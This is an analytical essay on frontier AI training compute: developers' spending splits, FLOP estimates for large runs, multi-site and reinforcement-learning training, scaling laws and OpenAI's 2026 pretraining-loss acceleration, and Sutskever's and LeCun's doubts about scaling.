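|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | – |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | more than $4.5 billion | less than $3 billion | – |
| MiniMax, October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% |
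| Z.ai, July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% |

A developer that trails the leaders can copy what worked for them, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

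These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations. During experiments, chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or prepare the next job. If chips did half as many operations per hour in experiments as in final runs, final runs that took 10% of the money would do 18% of the operations.

### The size of a run

Four numbers determine how much computation a training run performs:

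training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

For one million H100e:

1. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A million of them reach 9.89 × 10²⁰.
2. At 35% of peak, they perform about 3.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
3. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the run performs about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

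The calculation uses 16-bit speed, although Epoch AI defines the H100e by 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. Training with 8-bit numbers could therefore double the total if the chips stayed as busy and the model learned as well with less precise arithmetic. Of the models Denain and Wu studied, only MiniMax-M2 was trained this way.

The 35% is reasonable for pretraining on a well-built cluster. Meta reached 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Keeping a million chips this busy would be harder, since each would have to exchange data with many more chips.

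The table changes one number at a time.

| Run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 million H100e, 16-bit, 35% of peak, 100 days | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 6.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 20% of peak | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 165 days | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 470,000 H100e | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 100,000 H100e | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |

A 100-day run on a million H100e takes 2.4 billion chip-hours. Renting the chips would cost $3.6–7.2 billion at the $1.50–3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. An owner would pay less, about $2.1 billion for the same run, at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt of Blackwell chips.

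### From GPT-4 to the runs of 2026

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside researchers estimate it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, released in 2024, took 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI apparently improved on GPT-4 without a much larger training run.

GPT-4.5 was a much larger run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. At 35% of peak throughput, that is about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times GPT-4. The low and high ends give 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At about $2 per chip-hour, the middle estimate would have cost just under $400 million, so GPT-4.5 alone probably accounted for most of what OpenAI spent on final runs.

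Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more on the whole project, including experiments. OpenAI had found that additional training after pretraining brought large gains. Scaling up that training on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, and OpenAI faced competitive pressure to release a model soon. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

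The largest known training run of 2025 was probably xAI's Grok 4, at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by outside estimates. There is less evidence for 2026, and in May Epoch AI noted that it had little data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. Until early 2025, the compute used in the largest language model runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If growth continued at that rate after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would have reached 3–4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026.

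The size of the data centers suggests a somewhat lower figure. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site in May 2026, according to its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). By the middle of the year, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e in Memphis. Using all of them for 100 days would have allowed a run of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. Meta's gigawatt-scale Prometheus site, where it trained Muse Wonder, would allow about the same if it were full of Blackwell chips. Neither company is likely to have used a whole site for one run, so the largest runs behind the models of late 2026 were probably between 5 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could have made them larger.

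### Why one run rarely gets the whole fleet

OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a training run using one million would have taken 57% of its compute, more than its entire R&D share. OpenAI would have had to stop all other research for over three months and take chips away from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's usual division of compute would have left much less for final training runs. If the same fleet ran for a year at 35% of peak, with half of its compute going to R&D and a tenth of that half to final runs, those runs would total about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the compute in the million-chip example. With the same division, a fleet four times as large would allow almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of final runs a year.

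Experiments take so much of the compute budget because a mistake in a large run wastes a lot of compute. A developer could use the compute for one run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to do 100 runs that are each somewhat larger than GPT-4's. If those runs led to a method that made training 20% more efficient, the next large run would benefit without any new chips. Researchers also need results at several sizes to judge whether an idea that helps a small model will still help a large one.

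Mixed hardware is another obstacle. Chips work in step during pretraining, so fast chips have to wait for slow ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly. Different makes of chip also need different software. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI had about three of Nvidia's older Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips at the end of 2025. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast, so a run that used only Blackwell chips would have had about 63% of the combined computing speed of both types.

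Anthropic's chips are more varied and include Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Its largest single site at the end of 2025 was probably Amazon's campus in Indiana, with about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. The chips at that site could together have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, less than half the figure calculated from Anthropic's total compute.

Hardware failures also become more frequent as a run uses more chips. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run with a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes. Developers regularly save copies of the model so they can resume from the latest one, but with interruptions that frequent, they also need software that lets the other chips keep working while a faulty one is replaced.

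### Training across several sites

A developer can connect several sites for a training run too large for any one of them, but the amount of data the sites have to exchange makes this difficult. In the usual method, each group of chips processes different text and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. All the groups then combine their changes before the next step begins.

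Suppose two sites with a million H100e between them train a model with one trillion parameters, and each step covers 60 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a step needs 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations and lasts about one second. At two bytes per parameter, each site then has to send the other site two terabytes of changes. Sending that much within a second requires a connection that carries 16 terabits per second in each direction. Distance matters much less, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five milliseconds.

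Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. That shortens each training step without reducing the amount of data the sites must exchange, so they need an even faster connection. The developer can lengthen each step by including more text, but beyond a certain point the extra text in a step improves the model very little.

It can also let the sites exchange changes less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. This cuts the traffic by a factor of several hundred. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and combining them can produce a slightly worse model than one trained with the sites synchronized at every step.

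Several companies already train models across multiple sites. Google used more than one data center for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI said it had pretrained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once. Epoch AI based its chip count for GPT-4.5 mainly on one Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, so the run may have been larger than estimated if other sites contributed many chips. In late 2025, Microsoft connected its new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fiber network so they could work on the same job.

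### Reinforcement learning and the cost of generating text

Reinforcement learning spreads across sites more easily than pretraining. It repeats a cycle:

1. The current model makes many attempts at a set of tasks, such as fixing errors in a program.
2. Software, or another model, scores each attempt.
3. The training system adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.
4. The chips that generate attempts receive the updated model.

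Only the third step needs a large, tightly connected cluster. The chips that generate attempts can be elsewhere and of a different type, because they send back only text and scores. They also need new copies of the model, but every few minutes may be enough, compared with every second in the pretraining example.

The first step takes up much of the chips' time. The model writes one token at a time and must read its parameters from memory for each one, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Denain and Wu therefore assume that chips run at a much lower fraction of their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. They give 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix.

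Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the operations if the model trains on every attempt. But if the chips run at 5% of peak speed while generating and 35% while training, generation takes 70% of their time. That share is higher if the developer discards many of the attempts.

Total FLOP is therefore a poor measure of how many chips reinforcement learning needs. A million H100e running reinforcement learning at 10% of peak for 100 days perform about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of what the same chips would do in pretraining at the same cost. For its 2024 estimates, Epoch AI assumed that the training that produced OpenAI's first reasoning models used only 1–30% as much compute as training their base models. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of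 training, so two models trained with the same total FLOP can now differ greatly in cost.

### Users and agents compete for the same chips

Developers could use the chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning to serve customers instead. Customers wanted far more tokens in 2026 than before, largely because of agents. Gartner, a research firm cited by R&D World, estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as ordinary chatbots. It also expects the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. That is about 37% a year, far too slow to offset the growth in token demand, which was roughly tenfold a year in the spring.

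Cheaper computing can increase the total bill, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applied this to AI in April, reporting that costs were falling quickly but usage was rising faster, and that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's rapid growth had sharply increased its need for computing power, according to a New York Times report quoted in Parekh's newsletter *AI*.

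Anthropic's accounts show how strong the incentive can be to use compute for serving customers rather than training. In the first half of 2026, the company earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, or more than $5 in revenue per dollar of that compute. At that ratio, Anthropic could have earned over $25 billion by using the chips for a $5 billion training run to serve customers instead. This is an upper limit, because it would have had to find customers for all that extra capacity at the same prices. The revenue also depends on training, since customers pay for Claude because earlier training runs made it good.

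Developers ration compute in several ways. Anthropic limits how much its subscribers can use, with higher limits on its $100 and $200 monthly plans, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The company also offers a discount for work that can wait, which lets it move some requests to quieter hours and need fewer chips at peak times. When demand is low, it can use spare inference chips for research or reinforcement learning.

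Customer demand does not always take compute away from training. Microsoft supplies its own research teams before Azure's customers. Anthropic put at least half of its compute spending into R&D even as its revenue more than doubled from one quarter to the next. It could do this partly because it rented more chips at short notice and high prices, which let it avoid choosing between serving customers and training its next model.

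The shortage may have eased somewhat over the summer. Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second, and that price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without the cuts, revenue would have grown about 52%. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose 78% over the same period. A company gains little from cutting prices when it is already turning customers away, so Anthropic probably had more capacity to serve customers by then. But competition or models that are cheaper to run could also explain the cuts.

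SpaceX rents capacity at Colossus II to Anthropic while training Grok 5 there. The rent brings in money right away, although either company can cancel the deal on 90 days' notice. Giving Grok more chips would bring in money only if it led to a model that attracted customers.

Developers' own staff are becoming heavy users too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so it must slow soon. Until it does, agents that write code and run experiments will use a growing share of the chips that could otherwise run the experiments themselves.

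## What more training compute has bought

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it did not see in training. Loss falls as developers use more training compute, in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. But each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster than in earlier years, probably because the company scaled up its training runs and improved its methods.

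### How loss falls with compute

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave it 50% and 1.39 if it gave it 25%. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these token losses over a large body of text.

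In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell as a power of each of compute, training data and parameter count. Ten times the compute lowered loss by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion, for about the same compute. They also added a floor to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly:

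loss = floor + k ÷ compute^b

For their data, the floor was 1.69 and b was about 0.15. The constant k depends on the data and the training methods, and better methods make it smaller. The table starts from Chinchilla's training run and multiplies the compute by ten at each step.

| Training FLOP | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.940 | – |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.865 | 0.075 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.813 | 0.052 |
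| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.776 | 0.037 |

The last step uses 100 times as much compute as the first and brings half the improvement. With the same exponent, a training run with 150 times GPT-4's compute would remove just over half of the remaining loss above the floor. A million H100e could complete that run in 100 days.

Developers often train a smaller model on more text than Hoffmann's formula recommends. They accept a slightly higher loss than the same training compute could achieve because a smaller model costs less to serve to customers.

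### From loss to useful abilities

Customers pay for models that complete tasks. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that a training budget can predict how well models do this, which researchers had long doubted. When they kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, a simple power law linked the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks.

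That result covers pretraining, and two models with the same pretraining loss can still differ greatly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, one of the company's first reasoning models. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which also uses compute, so pretraining loss reflects only part of the improvement from training compute.

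The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reached a similar view of the whole field in February. Gains increasingly came from techniques that developers apply after initial training, but more compute for initial training still improved models.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The best evidence on recent pretraining comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a common measure for safety standards.

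METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.156 corresponds to a 17% rise in the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token, compared with a rise of about 2% a year at the earlier rate.

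The ratio is high partly because the earlier rate was low. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with more than ten times GPT-4's compute. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, METR's two lines imply an average fall in loss of just under 0.05 a year, so the pace in 2026 was roughly three times the long-run average.

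Some of the pattern could come from the way OpenAI measured loss:

- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, and loss per token can stay level while the model improves. Without a correction for this, progress before 2026 would look too slow.
- The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact.
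- The test contains only code. If OpenAI put more code into its training data, loss on this test would fall by more than loss on ordinary text.

None of these is likely to explain the whole break. The tokenizer change came almost two years earlier, and OpenAI's strongest models of autumn 2026 also did far better on tests unrelated to predicting code.

Even so, progress on broader measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much as progress on loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that this gap could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Under this hypothesis, a model with a better pretrained base may gain less than expected on a benchmark if it makes poorer use of a long chain of reasoning.

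Anthropic has since published its own curve, which also falls over time. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

### More compute or better methods

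OpenAI's chart shows loss by release date, and the company has not published the compute used to train each model. Raschka would "love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the x-axis". Without those figures, outsiders can only work out what increase in compute would have been enough to produce the change in loss.

Between February and mid-November 2026, METR's steeper line fell by about 0.12. The table below applies Hoffmann's exponent to that fall. The result depends on how far OpenAI's loss was above its floor in February, which is unknown.

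| Loss above the floor in February 2026 | Increase in compute needed for a fall of 0.12 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 380 times |
| 0.3 | about 28 times |
| 0.5 | about 6 times |

OpenAI could have increased its training compute about 20 times. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took at most about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs behind the models of late 2026 probably took between 5 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷. If OpenAI went from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, compute alone would explain the whole fall, provided loss had been at least 0.32 above the floor. If loss had been only 0.2 above it, better methods would also have had to make training 19 times as efficient. These figures are only a rough guide because the exponent comes from web text and older models.

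OpenAI's history makes a sudden jump plausible. gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and ran one or more larger training runs on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough time for a very large run, which usually takes three or four months.

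This explanation fits the timing and the growth in OpenAI's supply of chips, which increased about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. If the explanation is right, much of the acceleration came from training runs belatedly catching up with the chip supply, and loss should fall more slowly once they have. It would be much harder to explain the trend this way if loss kept falling by 0.156 a year through 2027.

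Training methods have also improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. At the eight-month rate, training becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year. They found that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods.

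Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency more directly. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes 3.7 times, for a combined gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and GPT-4 used about two million times as much, so the gains at frontier scale could be quite different.

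In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the company credited more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind knows how much compute it used, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it did not separate the effects of the two. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

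### A model of what happens if compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links compute to METR's time horizon, a measure that is easier to interpret than loss. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

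Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of the training methods:

horizon = F(A × C)

The second describes how methods improve, using a standard economic model of research in which E is the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

More experiments produce faster progress, to a degree set by λ. If β is greater than 1, ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so the same experiments bring slower progress. For any positive β, when E grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. Assuming that training and experiments take constant shares of R&D compute, Whitfill and colleagues reach their main result:

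growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in A × C. Because the time horizon and R&D compute both grew at constant rates over the period, γ must also have been constant. If growth in R&D compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too, because compute drives both the size of training runs and the improvement in methods.

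Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. On a logarithmic scale, compute and time horizon rose along nearly parallel lines.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. By one estimate, that slowdown would delay agents that can complete a month-long task half the time from 2029 to 2033, and agents that can do so 80% of the time by seven years.

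Slower growth in compute delays harder goals more. If growth in compute halved tomorrow and the horizon doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, a goal six doublings away would take three and a half years longer to reach, and one 12 doublings away would take seven years longer. Agents reach 50% reliability on a given task before they reach 80%, so fewer doublings remain to the 50% goal and the slowdown would delay it less.

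### Whether compute causes the trend

Two quantities that grow exponentially over the same period will always look related. OpenAI's staff, revenue and training data also grew quickly between 2018 and 2025, and any of them would have correlated fairly well with the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one part of the model separately by comparing language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods and mainly varied the compute. If the model is right, each family should form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the lines should have similar slopes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they corrected for language models whose size and training data were out of balance.

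This is much better evidence than the parallel trends because it holds methods fixed. But it covers only two families, most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the gains level off somewhat for the largest models. It also provides no evidence about the second equation, which links experiments to better methods.

More recent data fit the model less well. According to *METR Time Horizons*, AI models from 2024 and 2025 doubled their time horizon about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The model implies that growth in R&D compute should have sped up just as sharply, but at OpenAI it apparently did not. The company's total compute grew 3.2- to 4.5-fold in 2025, but the share for R&D fell from about three quarters to half, so R&D compute grew only two- to threefold.

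The most likely reason is that developers changed what they used the compute for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, as developers scaled up reinforcement learning and let models think for longer. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without tools, showed no acceleration. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the scale of reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with that of pretraining. A developer can make that shift only once, and it would move the longer trend forward by less than a year.

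A comparison of developers supports this. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (pseudonymous, begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and if reasoning training caused both changes, Anthropic adopted it at scale later than OpenAI.

These gains still required compute, because reinforcement learning uses a great deal of it. But Whitfill's model treats R&D compute as a single quantity, so it cannot predict a jump that comes from using compute differently. It is better suited to estimating the effects of a long slowdown than to forecasting any one year. It also does not cover differences between companies, such as Meta getting weaker results than Anthropic with nearly as much compute.

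### Why better methods may depend on compute

Better methods may depend on compute as well as on clever researchers, so progress could slow if compute stopped growing. There are two reasons to think so.

Some methods work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that discovered it early would see most of the benefit only after buying far more chips, but would then credit the whole gain to the method.

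The measured efficiency gain therefore depends on how much compute a developer uses to test its methods. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and performs as well as its 2025 methods would have with 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company instead tests the new methods with the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025, it measures a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the difference is usually small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

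The second reason is that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Research labor includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles a company's research labor and its compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. Doubling the pace of progress would take either 3.5 times the labor with the same compute, or twice as much of both.

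Anthropic, which METR studied with access to confidential data, is the clearest test case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this increase separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

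In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on R&D compute at more than twice its 2025 rate, which by Greenblatt's formula would speed up progress by more than a third. If ideas were getting harder to find, some of the extra compute may have been needed just to maintain the old pace. How much AI adds to researchers' labor is also uncertain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in code merged per contributor implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

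How much progress comes from AI rather than compute matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats the two differently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The threshold applies only if AI's research work, rather than more compute or other inputs, could plausibly be the cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders can't check the calculation in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

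## Sutskever's and LeCun's doubts about scale

Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun both doubt that more compute will turn today's models into AI that learns as well as a person does. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, thinks researchers don't yet know why people learn so reliably from so little data. LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks developers are building the wrong kind of model and training it on the wrong kind of data. Each has started a company to pursue an alternative. AI's mathematical proofs from November 2026 contradict some of their claims, mainly LeCun's, but are barely relevant to others.

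### How soon text could run out

In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining "as we know it" would end. He argued that compute keeps growing through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He also believed that existing data could still take AI further, according to Low (2024).

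Hoffmann's scaling results suggest that, to use its training compute well, a model should see about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. A 100-day run on a million H100e, or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would therefore suit a model with roughly 5 trillion parameters, trained on roughly 100 trillion tokens. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute would need about 1,000 trillion tokens.

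Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They had already adjusted the estimate for low-quality text and for training a model on the same text several times. A run nine times the size of the million-chip example would use all 300 trillion tokens. If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, developers would reach that point in about one and a half to three years.

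Sutskever is therefore probably right that the supply of text will limit ordinary pretraining, but it has not yet. In November 2024, he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's pretraining loss fit that description until early 2026, when it began to fall much faster. Developers can also train on images, video and synthetic data, and in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data.

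### Better learning instead of more scale

Sutskever made a broader case in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He mainly argued that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to others. He gave the example of a model that adds a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

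He suspected that developers make this worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He compared two students of competitive programming. The first practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the second practices for 100 hours and also does very well. The second would probably have the better career, but Sutskever thought models were more like the first.

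Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He concludes that people may have a better method of learning, which researchers could in principle reproduce.

Part of that method may be a value function, an estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, which then applies to every step. With a value function, it could learn after a thousand steps that an approach was unpromising. Sutskever expects this to save compute, but he does not think it is the missing piece, because a model could learn the same things without it, only more slowly.

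Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research, from about 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But by 2025, he said, models were already so large that making them 100 times larger would make a difference but not transform everything, and progress would again depend on new ideas. Three days after Patel published the interview, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder (2025)).

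The hundredfold claim is consistent with Hoffmann's formula, in which 100 times the compute removes about half of the loss above the floor. But the claim could still be wrong, because a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in useful abilities. No developer has tested it, since the largest runs behind the models of late 2026 were probably no more than six times the size of the largest known run of 2025.

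Sutskever expected AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly objects that he offered no evidence for this. He told Patel that he had many opinions about how to achieve such learning but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot judge his ideas.

### What Safe Superintelligence does with less compute

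Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. By the time he spoke to Patel, it had raised $3 billion and had no products. He argued that SSI therefore had nearly as much compute for research as its larger rivals, because they use much of theirs to serve customers and spread their research across product features and many kinds of model.

OpenAI's spending supports only part of this argument. It spent about $9 billion on R&D compute alone in 2025, three times what SSI had raised in total. But SSI could still have matched one large OpenAI project. With $1 billion a year, it could have rented about 57,000 H100s continuously at $2 an hour each, nearly as many as the middle estimate of the number used to train GPT-4.5.

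Sutskever also pointed out that earlier breakthroughs needed little compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model he helped create, ran on two GPUs. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs. Patel replied that the transformer became important only as researchers tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. A small company can discover a method with little compute, but it needs a much larger computer to find out whether it beats the best existing models.

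By Sutskever's account, SSI has now reached that stage. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in the company and would supply Vera Rubin systems that increase its compute tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that the company had until then relied mainly on Google's TPUs. It also quotes Sutskever saying that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

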